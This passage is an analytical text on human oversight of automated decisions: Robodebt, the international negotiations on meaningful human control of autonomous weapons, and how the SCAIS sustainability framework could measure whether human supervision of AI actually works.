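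Reviewing decisions only on request can require far fewer officers than reviewing every decision. If recipients had disputed one in twenty of the 20,000 weekly Robodebt notices, and each dispute had taken an hour, 27 officers could have handled them, instead of the 540 needed to review every notice. But part of that reduction comes from shifting officers' work to recipients, such as finding payslips from years ago. Robodebt also did not save the government money overall, as Murray and colleagues put its net cost at A$565 million.

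Civil-society groups object more to weak wording. After the commission reported, digital-rights advocates wanted a right like the one in the GDPR and thought the proposed transparency duties were too weak, according to Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Yet the GDPR restricts "solely" automated decisions, and an organisation can try to escape that restriction by adding a clerk to the process. "Meaningful" is a better term, but Green found that none of the seven documents that rely on it define it precisely. For some uses, such as facial recognition by police, some campaigners want a ban instead of better wording.

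Stricter wording can also have perverse effects. Some guidance treats a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often, which gives reviewers a reason to disagree with correct outputs. Green responds that an agency that expects frequent overrides should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

The reliability threshold is the easiest rule to verify where errors come to light, and it avoids making a powerless person take the blame. Google's car project, which became Waymo, gave up on cars that hand control back to a driver in difficult moments because its designers could not make the handover safe. For welfare debts, a threshold is useful as a condition for starting, but it leaves the student whose income was wrongly averaged with nobody to talk to.

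Legislators can combine the rules within one programme. A benefits office could raise payments automatically once tests had shown that the calculation was right. Before demanding money back, an official would have to contact the person and look at actual earnings, and the office would collect nothing while an appeal was open. This would cost more than sending letters as Robodebt did, but most of the extra cost would arise in the cases where a mistake does the most harm.

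## Human control over autonomous weapons

A warship's crew has little time to respond to an approaching missile. If the missile flies at 1 kilometre a second and the radar detects it 20 kilometres away, the crew has 20 seconds. Navies have long used defences that automatically detect and fire at incoming missiles. In Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, explains that soldiers oversee such a system but do not approve each strike.

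The ship's defences are an autonomous weapon because, once a person has activated them, they select and attack targets without further human action. This definition depends on what a weapon does, so it also covers devices without AI. One researcher quoted in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* includes anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on them. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2022), an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. A News points out that the person who activates it may therefore not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

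### Drones, missiles and targeting software

A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if its pilot chooses each target and decides to fire, even if the drone flies itself. A missile that steers itself towards a tank a soldier has picked out is not autonomous either.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, their expert group agreed on a definition based on what a system "is capable of" doing. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the designers' purpose does not matter, so an army could not exempt a drone that can attack on its own by calling that ability a backup function. The chair also said that a weapon is autonomous if it chooses its own target from a class,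 such as tanks, but not if it attacks a particular formation that the attackers have identified.

Software that recommends targets falls outside the definition of autonomous weapons because a person still decides on each attack. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy considers the talks "very narrow" for this reason. He told AFP, whose report Gulf News carried, that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war against Iran. A single commander approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. Rickli's figure does not show how many people shared the work or how many of the targets came from software, but approval at such a pace can easily become a formality, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not prevent.

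### The phrase "meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that someone who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. The phrase moved the debate from how intelligent the machines were to what people still had to do.

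Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the parties to the CCW agreed in the same year to hold expert meetings on the subject. A formal expert group followed in 2017. A year later, Human Rights Watch (2018) asked the group for a treaty requiring meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. It said this would amount to a ban on weapons without such control.

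Other countries used the phrase with different aims. China holds that autonomous weapons must remain under meaningful human control to comply with the laws of war, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. Yet in September 2026 China asked only for a "mutually acceptable" plan for further work, while Austria and others wanted treaty negotiations.

The wording gradually became less demanding. The expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The final text has "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer modifies "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text explains that humans exercise the control. Italy understood that they could do so directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated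 for the record that nothing in the text requires constant, direct control. Both a warship's crew and a commander who loses contact with a weapon after launching it could meet this standard.

### The American directive

The US defence department's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

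The directive allows autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them. The exceptions include supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden attack. The department must test weapons realistically, and a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended must stop or ask an operator before continuing.

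A commander can exercise judgment over a weapon without keeping control of it, as when she launches a missile that nobody can recall. But requiring human judgment differs less from requiring meaningful human control than it seems to, because on philosophical accounts of meaningful human control, people can also secure control in advance by restricting where and how a machine operates. "Appropriate" and "meaningful" are equally vague, and the dispute is largely about who defines them. Under the directive, the department does. In the CCW talks, American delegates consistently opposed fixed formulas for human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

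### Control without approving each strike

If nobody approves individual strikes, people must exercise most of their control before the weapon is activated. The December 2025 draft listed ways to do this, each with a weakness.

| Measure | What it achieves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the type of target | The weapon looks only for things it can recognise well, such as incoming missiles | A military radar may stand on a building that civilians also use |
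| Limit the area | The weapon stays where there are few civilians | Civilians move, and jamming can mislead its navigation |
| Limit the duration | Less can change between activation and attack | A soldier can surrender in seconds |
| Limit the number of attacks | One fault does less damage | The first attack may be the wrong one |
| Forbid the weapon to change its own mission | It stays within what its commander authorised | A fixed mission can become outdated |
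| Deactivate it, or have it deactivate or destroy itself | People can stop it, or it stops by itself after a time | Stopping it from outside needs a working link and someone who notices the danger |

Limits on how long and where a weapon searches can make up for imperfect reliability. Suppose a weapon searches for military lorries, and its software misidentifies one in 1,000 civilian lorries as a target. If it searches for ten hours and passes 200 civilian lorries an hour, it misidentifies two on average. If its commander limits the search to half an hour, the average falls to 0.1. If she also chooses an area with a tenth of the traffic, it falls to 0.01.

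Better software alone would need an error rate of one in 200,000 to achieve the same result. By the rule of three, testers would need 600,000 trials without a mistake to demonstrate that rate, compared with 3,000 for a rate of one in 1,000. Tight limits therefore let an army use a weapon whose reliability it can test. They also compare well with live oversight, since a person who stopped nine in ten wrong attacks during the ten-hour search would reduce the average number of wrong attacks only from 2 to 0.2.

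The limits make the weapons less effective, because a weapon that searches for only half an hour finds fewer real targets. They also apply to each weapon separately, so an army that launched 1,000 of these weapons under the strictest limits could still hit about ten civilian lorries. The errors might also cluster, for instance if farmers in one region drive old army lorries that the software always misidentifies.

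Testing is harder for weapons than for most other systems because the enemy tries to make the tests irrelevant, for example by disguising a missile launcher as a delivery van or parking it beside real vans. A failure rate measured on a test range is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in battle. If a weapon learned during a mission, its test results would also become out of date. The December draft specifically mentioned real-time machine learning when it said that a weapon should not significantly change its mission without human intervention.

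The ability to deactivate a weapon seems the closest substitute for approving each strike, but an enemy could block the order to stop by jamming the radio link. Armies want autonomy partly because remotely piloted drones are vulnerable to the same jamming. The December draft allowed for jamming by accepting a weapon that destroys or deactivates itself in place of one that people can stop. A timer can trigger this reliably and cannot be jammed, but it does so regardless of what is happening on the ground.

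Ship defences are the easiest case for these forms of control. An incoming missile has a distinctive speed and course, there are few civilians on the high seas, and the crew can switch the system off. The EU expert group's rule that less oversight calls for more testing works reasonably well here, but much less well for a drone searching for soldiers in a town, where conditions vary more and a mistake is harder to recognise.

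### The case for new prohibitions

The ICRC wants countries to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and autonomous weapons that target human beings directly, and to restrict all others. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, asks for much the same.

The best argument for human control is that when a commander activates a weapon, she cannot know who will have surrendered by the time it attacks, perhaps an hour later. The laws of war protect soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that, judging by current technology, such weapons cannot recognize the signs by which a human would identify these soldiers.

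A legal analysis by Sari (2026) supports part of this argument. Sari divides an attacker's duty to verify targets into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and identifying the specific person or object. Because the duty concerns the actual target, it lasts until someone or something has identified that target, so a commander cannot complete it when she activates the weapon. Either the machine may lawfully do some of the verifying, or many uses of autonomous weapons are already illegal.

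Haines's argument is weaker in assuming that people would recognise surrender better than machines. Gunners who fire at map coordinates 20 kilometres away cannot see anyone surrender. An autonomous weapon should be compared with the weapon an army would otherwise use, and a machine that recognised a white flag even half the time might do better than artillery. The argument also depends on the current state of the technology, which may improve.

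If machines did improve enough, supporters of a ban would have to rely on their moral argument. Human Rights Watch holds that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a life and reduces its targets to objects. It appeals to the Martens clause, a provision of the laws of war under which the principles of humanity and the public conscience protect people where no specific rule does. An artillery shell cannot appreciate the value of a life either, but supporters can reply that a person chose where to aim it. A person also chooses where to send an autonomous weapon, though usually with a less definite idea of whom it will kill. This is a difference of degree, so it supports strict limits more clearly than a complete ban.

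### The case for existing law

Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules because they think existing law suffices. The laws of war already require precautions and forbid attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon. A rule that a person must approve every strike would outlaw the defences that protect a ship's crew. A treaty written now could also block weapons more accurate than those in use. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia claimed that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm, but gave no figures. At the same meeting, India warned against stigmatising new technology.

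The first point is a good argument against requiring human approval of every strike, but few supporters of a treaty ask for that. The ICRC's proposals would still allow ship defences.

The weakest premise is that countries will apply the general rules similarly without agreeing on details. Russia wants each country to decide for itself what form human control should take. The United States told the meeting that experts still had to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when an army must review a modified one. If government lawyers need several more years to answer these questions, a commander can hardly answer them from the existing rules.

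Countries also have different legal obligations. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether each new weapon is legal, but the United States, India, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it. Türkiye accepted the September text only on the understanding that each country would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, notes in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that supporters of new rules also see a gap in responsibility, because the laws of war bind states and people, not machines. If a weapon kills farmers its commander did not intend or expect to harm, a court may be unable to convict her of a war crime. Her country can still be responsible, so the gap concerns individuals more than states. A duty to test the weapon and limit its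 use would give investigators specific requirements to check.

### The expert group's text of September 2026

The expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 before it adopted its report on the night of 4 September. The report, which is not binding, includes a definition, a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures on responsibility.

The group dropped much of the draft before finalizing it. The chair deleted a paragraph that Austria said dealt with manufacturing, among other things. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some countries rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties they already had. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among those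 that insisted on further changes, and that the final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Reliability was dropped from the text late. On 3 September Armenia was still thanking the chair for keeping safeguards on it. The omission matters because, when no one approves each strike, a commander's control depends on knowing how the weapon will behave. According to the chair's summary, the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, which preserves some of the idea of predictability. But a commander may understand that a weapon misidentifies one lorry in ten, and the text apparently sets no limit on the error rate.

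### The vote and the Review Conference

In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations with 163 votes in favour. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). A 2023 resolution had received 164 votes, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, but it mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views in a report. Support held steady although the demand had become much stronger. The United States had not opposed the earlier resolution. Neither resolution is binding, so a vote in favour commits a government to little.

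The CCW's Review Conference, which takes place every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. The United States proposed five years to draft non-binding guidelines. Decisions need consensus, so any party can block them. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, cites a report in The Guardian that Russia drew out the talks and obstructed stricter limits.

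The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and the parties settled on "develop". Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the agreed word as "elaborate".

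Campaigners called this a "watered-down mandate", while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement". Both views have some merit. The previous mandate required only elements of a possible instrument, so the experts now have a more definite task. But the same countries can still block a binding protocol in 2028, and the new mandate gives them no reason to change their minds.

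Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as countries did in the 1990s when they banned anti-personnel mines. The United States never joined that treaty, but it gradually stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stocks. The precedent has become less encouraging because several European countries have recently left the mine treaty over threats from Russia. South Africa wants to negotiate binding rules but warns against doing so outside the CCW, since a separate treaty might not include the countries that are building these weapons.

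## Human intervention as a criterion in sustainability assessment

Most laws that require human control aim to prevent particular harms, such as an unlawful attack or a wrongly refused loan. Some researchers also count human control towards the sustainability of an AI system, along with the electricity it uses and the wages of the people who label its data. Anyone who combines such different things in one assessment has to decide how to measure each, and whether good results on one can make up for bad results on another.

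### Three dimensions of sustainability

In 1987 a United Nations commission defined sustainable development, in essence, as meeting people's needs today without leaving future generations unable to meet theirs. Since a UN conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, people have usually divided the idea into three dimensions. Rohde, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Nachhaltigkeitskriterien für künstliche Intelligenz*, a German report whose title means "sustainability criteria for artificial intelligence", describe them roughly as follows:

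- Environmental sustainability means staying within planetary boundaries, the limits on things like greenhouse gases and freshwater use beyond which damage becomes irreversible. AI affects them through electricity and hardware.
- Social sustainability means meeting basic needs, protecting vulnerable groups and leaving people free to shape their lives. An AI system harms it if it discriminates or restricts human autonomy.
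- Economic sustainability means that the economy serves the needs of present and future people within environmental limits. A firm can therefore be profitable for decades without being sustainable in this sense. For AI, the main concerns are jobs, working conditions and the market power of a few large companies.

In 2021 the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe distinguished AI for sustainability from the sustainability of AI. AI for sustainability is about what people use AI for. Software that analyses satellite images, for example, can help farmers or speed up the search for oil. The sustainability of AI is about the system itself, from its design to its daily use, and human oversight belongs mainly here. A program that controls the heating in a housing estate may save a lot of gas, which is AI for sustainability, and still leave a tenant in a freezing flat because nobody can override it.

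### The SCAIS framework

Sustainability Criteria and Indicators for Artificial Intelligence Systems (SCAIS) is a framework for assessing the sustainability of AI itself. *Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI* (Rohde, Wagner et al., 2023) sets out the framework's 19 criteria and 67 indicators, which are observable items that help an assessor judge whether a system meets a criterion.

| Dimension | Criteria | Indicators | Examples of criteria |
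|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (applies to all the others) | 6 | 11 | Defined responsibilities, risk management, complaint mechanism |
| Social | 6 | 23 | Fairness, data protection, technical reliability and human supervision |
| Environmental | 4 | 22 | Energy consumption, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Economic | 3 | 11 | Market diversity, working conditions and jobs |

The framework came out of SustAIn, a project that ran from November 2020 to January 2024 with funding from the German environment ministry. The researchers reviewed 112 academic publications from 2019 to 2021 and eight existing assessment schemes, such as the Canadian government's. They grouped the impacts they found into criteria, wrote a profile of each, and then chose indicators. They took some indicators from the literature but had to invent many of the economic ones because there was little to draw on.

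The researchers then turned the indicators that a company could assess itself into a questionnaire. Four organisations that develop AI tried it. The researchers interviewed them before and afterwards, and revised the questionnaire. Experts from industry, politics and universities discussed the indicators in two workshops.

A pre-test with four organisations can reveal confusing questions, but it cannot show that high scores are associated with less harm. Outsiders cannot examine the answers because the researchers agreed not to publish them. The framework also focuses on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. Switching off such a system is often enough to prevent further harm. An AI agent may already have sent messages and deleted files before it is switched off, so someone also has to reverse those actions.

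### The criterion on human supervision

Criterion 9, "technical reliability & human supervision", belongs to the social dimension. Its three indicators are performance control, data quality and the opportunity for human control. In the German report's reasoning, human oversight is partly a means of making a system reliable and partly a protection for people's autonomy. The report's profile of the criterion is much more demanding than the indicators derived from it.

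| Subject | What the profile recommends | What the indicator records |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Look for weaknesses before launch, protect the system from attacks and estimate how it behaves in unexpected situations | Mechanisms for performance control exist |
| Data | Use current, complete, representative and reliable data, and check where they come from | Measures to ensure data quality exist |
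| Human control | Check safety before launch, have people monitor the system in use, and let them abort, pause or overwrite its results at any time | Measures exist that make human intervention possible |

The indicator omits the most from the profile in the last row. A system with a stop button but nobody monitoring it would satisfy the indicator but not the profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Assessing the Sustainability of AI* (2022), a plain-language summary by one of the project's partners, likewise says only that human intervention "should be possible".

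The project's checklists for developers have a similar gap. AlgorithmWatch's *Step by Step Towards Sustainable AI* (2023) includes human supervision in the planning and development phases. During planning, for example, developers have to settle how people can remedy harmful operations. Once the system is in use, the checklists have a general item on monitoring risks but none on human supervision. A company that followed them would therefore arrange human control before launch, but no item would specifically cover checking later whether it works.

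The questionnaire became an online self-assessment tool in 2023. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Sustainable Is My AI?* (2023), it is for organisations that develop or buy AI, and gives them traffic-light results and recommendations. It exists only in German. Users answer up to 66 questions and receive points in ten groups. The tool is still available although the project has ended, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SustAIn* page.

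Some of the tool's recommendations go beyond written policies. In a fictitious example from Rohde and colleagues, a company's code of ethics mentions human oversight. The tool would count this as a good first step and suggest an internal body that monitors compliance and can object to what the developers are doing.

However, nobody outside the company checks its answers. The German report relied on self-reports because companies had no duty to publish most of the information. An outside audit would be harder to manipulate, and researchers are still working on one. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) presents an audit method, developed with NGOs and a council of stakeholders, for AI projects that claim to serve sustainability or the public interest.

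### Where oversight belongs

The SCAIS framework puts human oversight in the social dimension, which makes sense for systems that decide about people. If a program wrongly refuses a family's application for aid, an official who can reverse the refusal protects the family's income and gives them someone to talk to. But human intervention can also prevent environmental and economic damage. If an AI system running a sewage works misreads a sensor and is about to release untreated water into a river, an engineer who stops it protects the fish, the drinking water downstream and the town's budget.

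Oversight could therefore be a governance criterion. The German report created this group for criteria that it could not clearly assign to one dimension because they affect all three, and the sewage works example suggests that oversight does too. The governance group already covers parts of oversight. The section on risk management mentions human control as a fallback when something goes wrong, and the complaint mechanism lets users report unfair decisions. Under working conditions, the report also includes opportunities to intervene as one thing to consider when an employer introduces AI. Human intervention therefore appears in the governance, social and economic parts of the framework, but only one criterion names human supervision.

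Moving the human intervention criterion to governance has a drawback, because most governance indicators record documents and responsibilities. An assessor could easily give a company full marks for a chart that names the overseer without learning that she has 90 seconds to review each case.

The EU expert group treated human oversight as a requirement separate from both technical robustness and societal and environmental well-being. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI likewise has separate principles for "human oversight and determination" and sustainability. The AI Act also gives oversight and sustainability different legal force. Providers of high-risk systems must make human oversight possible. Article 95 mostly leaves environmental sustainability to voluntary codes of conduct, which might commit a company to energy-efficient programming, although providers of general-purpose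 models must document the models' energy consumption. A company can therefore comply with the oversight rules without trying to save any energy.

With a separate requirement, good data cannot conceal bad oversight, as they can in criterion 9. But if a sustainability assessment includes every property that people want from AI, "sustainable" means little more than "good". Rohde and colleagues deliberately included impacts that earlier researchers had not discussed in terms of sustainability, partly because a broad scope makes conflicts between impacts visible. That is a fair reason for a broad assessment, but a weaker one for giving the result a single label, since a buyer who reads "sustainable AI" will probably think of electricity.

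Oversight seems best treated as a governance condition and reported separately, because it affects all three dimensions of sustainability and readers should be able to see its result without working backwards from a total. Reporting it separately would achieve little, though, if the assessor still recorded only that a person is able to intervene.

### What the indicator measures

The indicator for human control excludes systems that nobody can stop or correct. This has some value, but the requirement is easy to meet. Uber's test car in Tempe, Robodebt and the scoring system whose clerk confirms every score without reading it would all have met it.

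Elsewhere, the framework goes beyond yes-or-no questions. For example, one indicator in the German report is the share of discarded hardware, by weight, that a company recycles. A comparable indicator for human control would measure what the overseers achieve. The four measures below are a proposal inferred from the evidence on overseers and are not part of SCAIS.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
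|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on planted errors | Insert known errors, stop them from taking effect, and count how many the overseers correct | The planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones |
| False overrides | Include outputs known to be right and count how many the overseers replace with wrong ones | In disputed cases, the "known" answer may itself be wrong |
| Time to a safe state | Hold unannounced drills, and time them from the first sign of a fault until the system can do no further harm | A drill on a quiet morning is easier than a real failure at night |
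| Cases per overseer | Divide the cases in each shift by the overseers on duty | An average hides the busiest hours |

The first two measures only make sense together. For the third, the slowest drill is more informative than the average. Robodebt reached 20,000 notices a week, and at that rate each working day between a decision to stop and the actual stop would have meant another 4,000 notices. Cases per overseer measures workload rather than outcomes, but it is easy to collect and often explains a poor hit rate.

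Suppose two benefits offices use the same program, and both report that an official can intervene in every decision.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| A person can intervene | Yes | Yes |
| Planted errors corrected | 15 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Right outputs wrongly overridden | 20 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Slowest drill | 2 days | 10 minutes |
| Cases per official in an 8-hour shift | 400 | 40 |

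The existing indicator does not distinguish between these offices. If the program errs in 2 percent of cases, the officials in office B correct more errors than they add. Those in office A add more than six errors for every one they correct, so applicants there would be better off if nobody reviewed the program's decisions.

Fifty planted errors are enough to separate these two offices but not to rank similar ones. Office B's result of 80 percent is compatible with a true hit rate between about 67 and 89 percent.

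A practical objection is that few organisations would have these figures. When the SustAIn researchers first talked to companies, some could state the energy consumption of their IT as a whole, but rarely that of their AI systems. Companies found questions about procedures easier to answer, which is a good reason for asking them. The researchers still kept the energy figures in the assessment, because a company that cannot answer a question learns what it ought to record. The same reasoning supports asking for a hit rate.

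The assessor has to decide how to treat a missing measurement. Scoring it as zero makes a careful office that has never planted errors to test its oversight look as bad as a careless one, while excluding it from the score gives offices with poor results a reason not to report them. Displaying "not measured" beside the score is more honest. Small organisations could start with a drill and a count of cases, which take little effort.

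### Weak and strong sustainability in a score

In the 1990s, researchers argued about whether people can replace natural capital, such as forests and a stable climate, with things they make. Supporters of weak sustainability think people largely can, so a country that fells a forest and invests the proceeds in schools and machinery may be no worse off. Supporters of strong sustainability think people cannot, since no machine can do what a stable climate does. They therefore want to limit the loss of nature, however much wealth a country builds up in exchange.

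The same disagreement arises whenever an assessor adds up points. Suppose two systems are each scored out of 10 in ten groups, one of which is human control. The first gets 0 for human control and 9 in each of the other nine groups, while the second gets 7 in every group.

| Method | First system | Second system | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 81 | 70 | First |
| Total, with a minimum of 5 points in every group | Fails | 70 | Second |

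Adding up the scores for each criterion follows the logic of weak sustainability, because energy savings can offset a lack of human control, whereas taking the lowest score as the overall result reflects strong sustainability, which does not allow such offsetting.

Other remedies are less dependable. The assessor could give human control more weight, but the second system would rank higher only if that weight rose from 10 percent of the total to more than 22 percent. The assessor could also use the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Any zero score makes this mean zero, so the first system would rank lower. But if it scored one point for human control, its mean would be 7.2 and it would again rank above the second system.

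A minimum also has to apply to human control separately, rather than to criterion 9 as a whole. A system that gets 10 points for performance control, 10 for data quality and 0 for human control averages 6.7 on criterion 9 and meets a minimum of 5. SustAIn's tool reports points by group, so users can see a weak group that a grand total would hide, but good answers can still make up for bad ones within a group.

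The German report leans towards the strong view. It treats planetary boundaries as limits that economic activity must stay within, and it says its aim is to set minimum requirements for all AI systems. Points that can offset each other are poorly suited to expressing such requirements.

Strong sustainability is a theory about nature, and it applies to human control only by analogy. One important similarity is that the benefit and the harm go to different people. The tenant in the freezing flat does not benefit from the gas that the heating program saves. If she did, she might reasonably accept some risk in return, but an assessor cannot accept it for her.

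The analogy also fails in another respect, because reliability can sometimes replace live oversight. A strict minimum for live intervention would rule out automatic grid protection, which acts too fast for anyone to step in. The minimum should therefore require protection from serious harm. A provider could meet it by showing that its overseers catch errors or, where nobody can act in time, by providing strong evidence of reliability and having people decide where and how to use the system.

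With a minimum score, a small difference in results can also decide whether an office passes or fails. If an office had to catch 35 of 50 planted errors to pass, one that catches 75 percent of errors on average would fail about one time in six by chance. A second test would be fairer than an immediate fail.

### Trade-offs with energy and labour

SCAIS gives credit for choosing simpler models because they use less electricity, and Rohde and colleagues suggest that they could also help with effective oversight. For example, an official can check a six-factor formula by hand, but nobody can check a billion-parameter network that way.

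However, a simpler model may make more mistakes. In the earlier benefits example, 800 of the program's 2,000 errors remained after review. A simpler program that makes 3,000 errors would leave 800 or fewer only if officials caught at least 2,200 of them, or about 73 percent. The mixed results of experiments with explanations are a reason to test whether officials would catch that many rather than assume it.

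Testing usually takes little electricity compared with normal use, but the proportion is much higher for systems with few users. If each run used 10 watt-hours, the 30,000 runs needed to support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 uses would take 300 kilowatt-hours, roughly a month's electricity for a European household. A hundred hospitals that each used the system 200 times a day would use that much in a day and a half. A single hospital would take 150 days, so repeating the test after every monthly update would use more electricity than the patients' cases.

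Developers also need people to supply the correct answers for the test. They can pay specialists, or they can pay online workers very little. The second option would improve the reliability score but undermine fair wages, another SCAIS indicator.

Redundancy can use more energy than testing because it consumes energy every time people use the system. Checking every output with a second model of the same size roughly doubles electricity use, and it may add less safety than expected because models tend to make similar mistakes. If the second model checks only the tenth of outputs for which the first model's confidence is lowest, electricity use rises by only about 10 percent.

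Some measures that save energy also reduce control. Rohde and colleagues point out that moving computation to large cloud data centres often saves energy but may strengthen the few companies that own them. A hospital that rents a model from one of these companies also risks unannounced updates to the model.

Labour is usually the largest cost of oversight. In the two invented benefits offices, reviewing 100,000 applications a year takes 250 shifts at office A's pace, or about one full-time official, and 2,500 shifts at office B's pace, or about twelve officials. If the program referred only its 10,000 least certain cases, office B's careful review would take the same 250 shifts as office A's hasty review of all 100,000, but errors in the other 90,000 cases would mostly go unnoticed.

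Review also affects the people who do it. In their German report, Rohde and colleagues recommend that employers assess in advance whether AI will make jobs more monotonous, erode skills or increase surveillance. Where a system takes over part of a job, the tasks left to people should suit the skills they used before. An official who confirms 400 outputs a shift has the kind of job they warn against. More varied work with time to investigate is better for the official and probably helps her notice errors, so the interests of staff and applicants mostly coincide here.

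Measuring human oversight conflicts with protecting working conditions. To find out how many errors overseers catch, an employer has to watch them work, plant errors and time their reactions, and the German report lists excessive monitoring as a harm under working conditions. An employer can soften this by telling staff that some errors are planted, publishing results only for whole teams, and responding to a poor result first with more time or better information. But a team average won't show that one official misses nearly every error, and the families whose cases she handles bear the consequences. Rohde and colleagues think that some trade-offs of this kind have no complete solution and that society has to negotiate them. In an office, that would mean agreeing on the rules with staff before planting any errors, and giving applicants a say as well.
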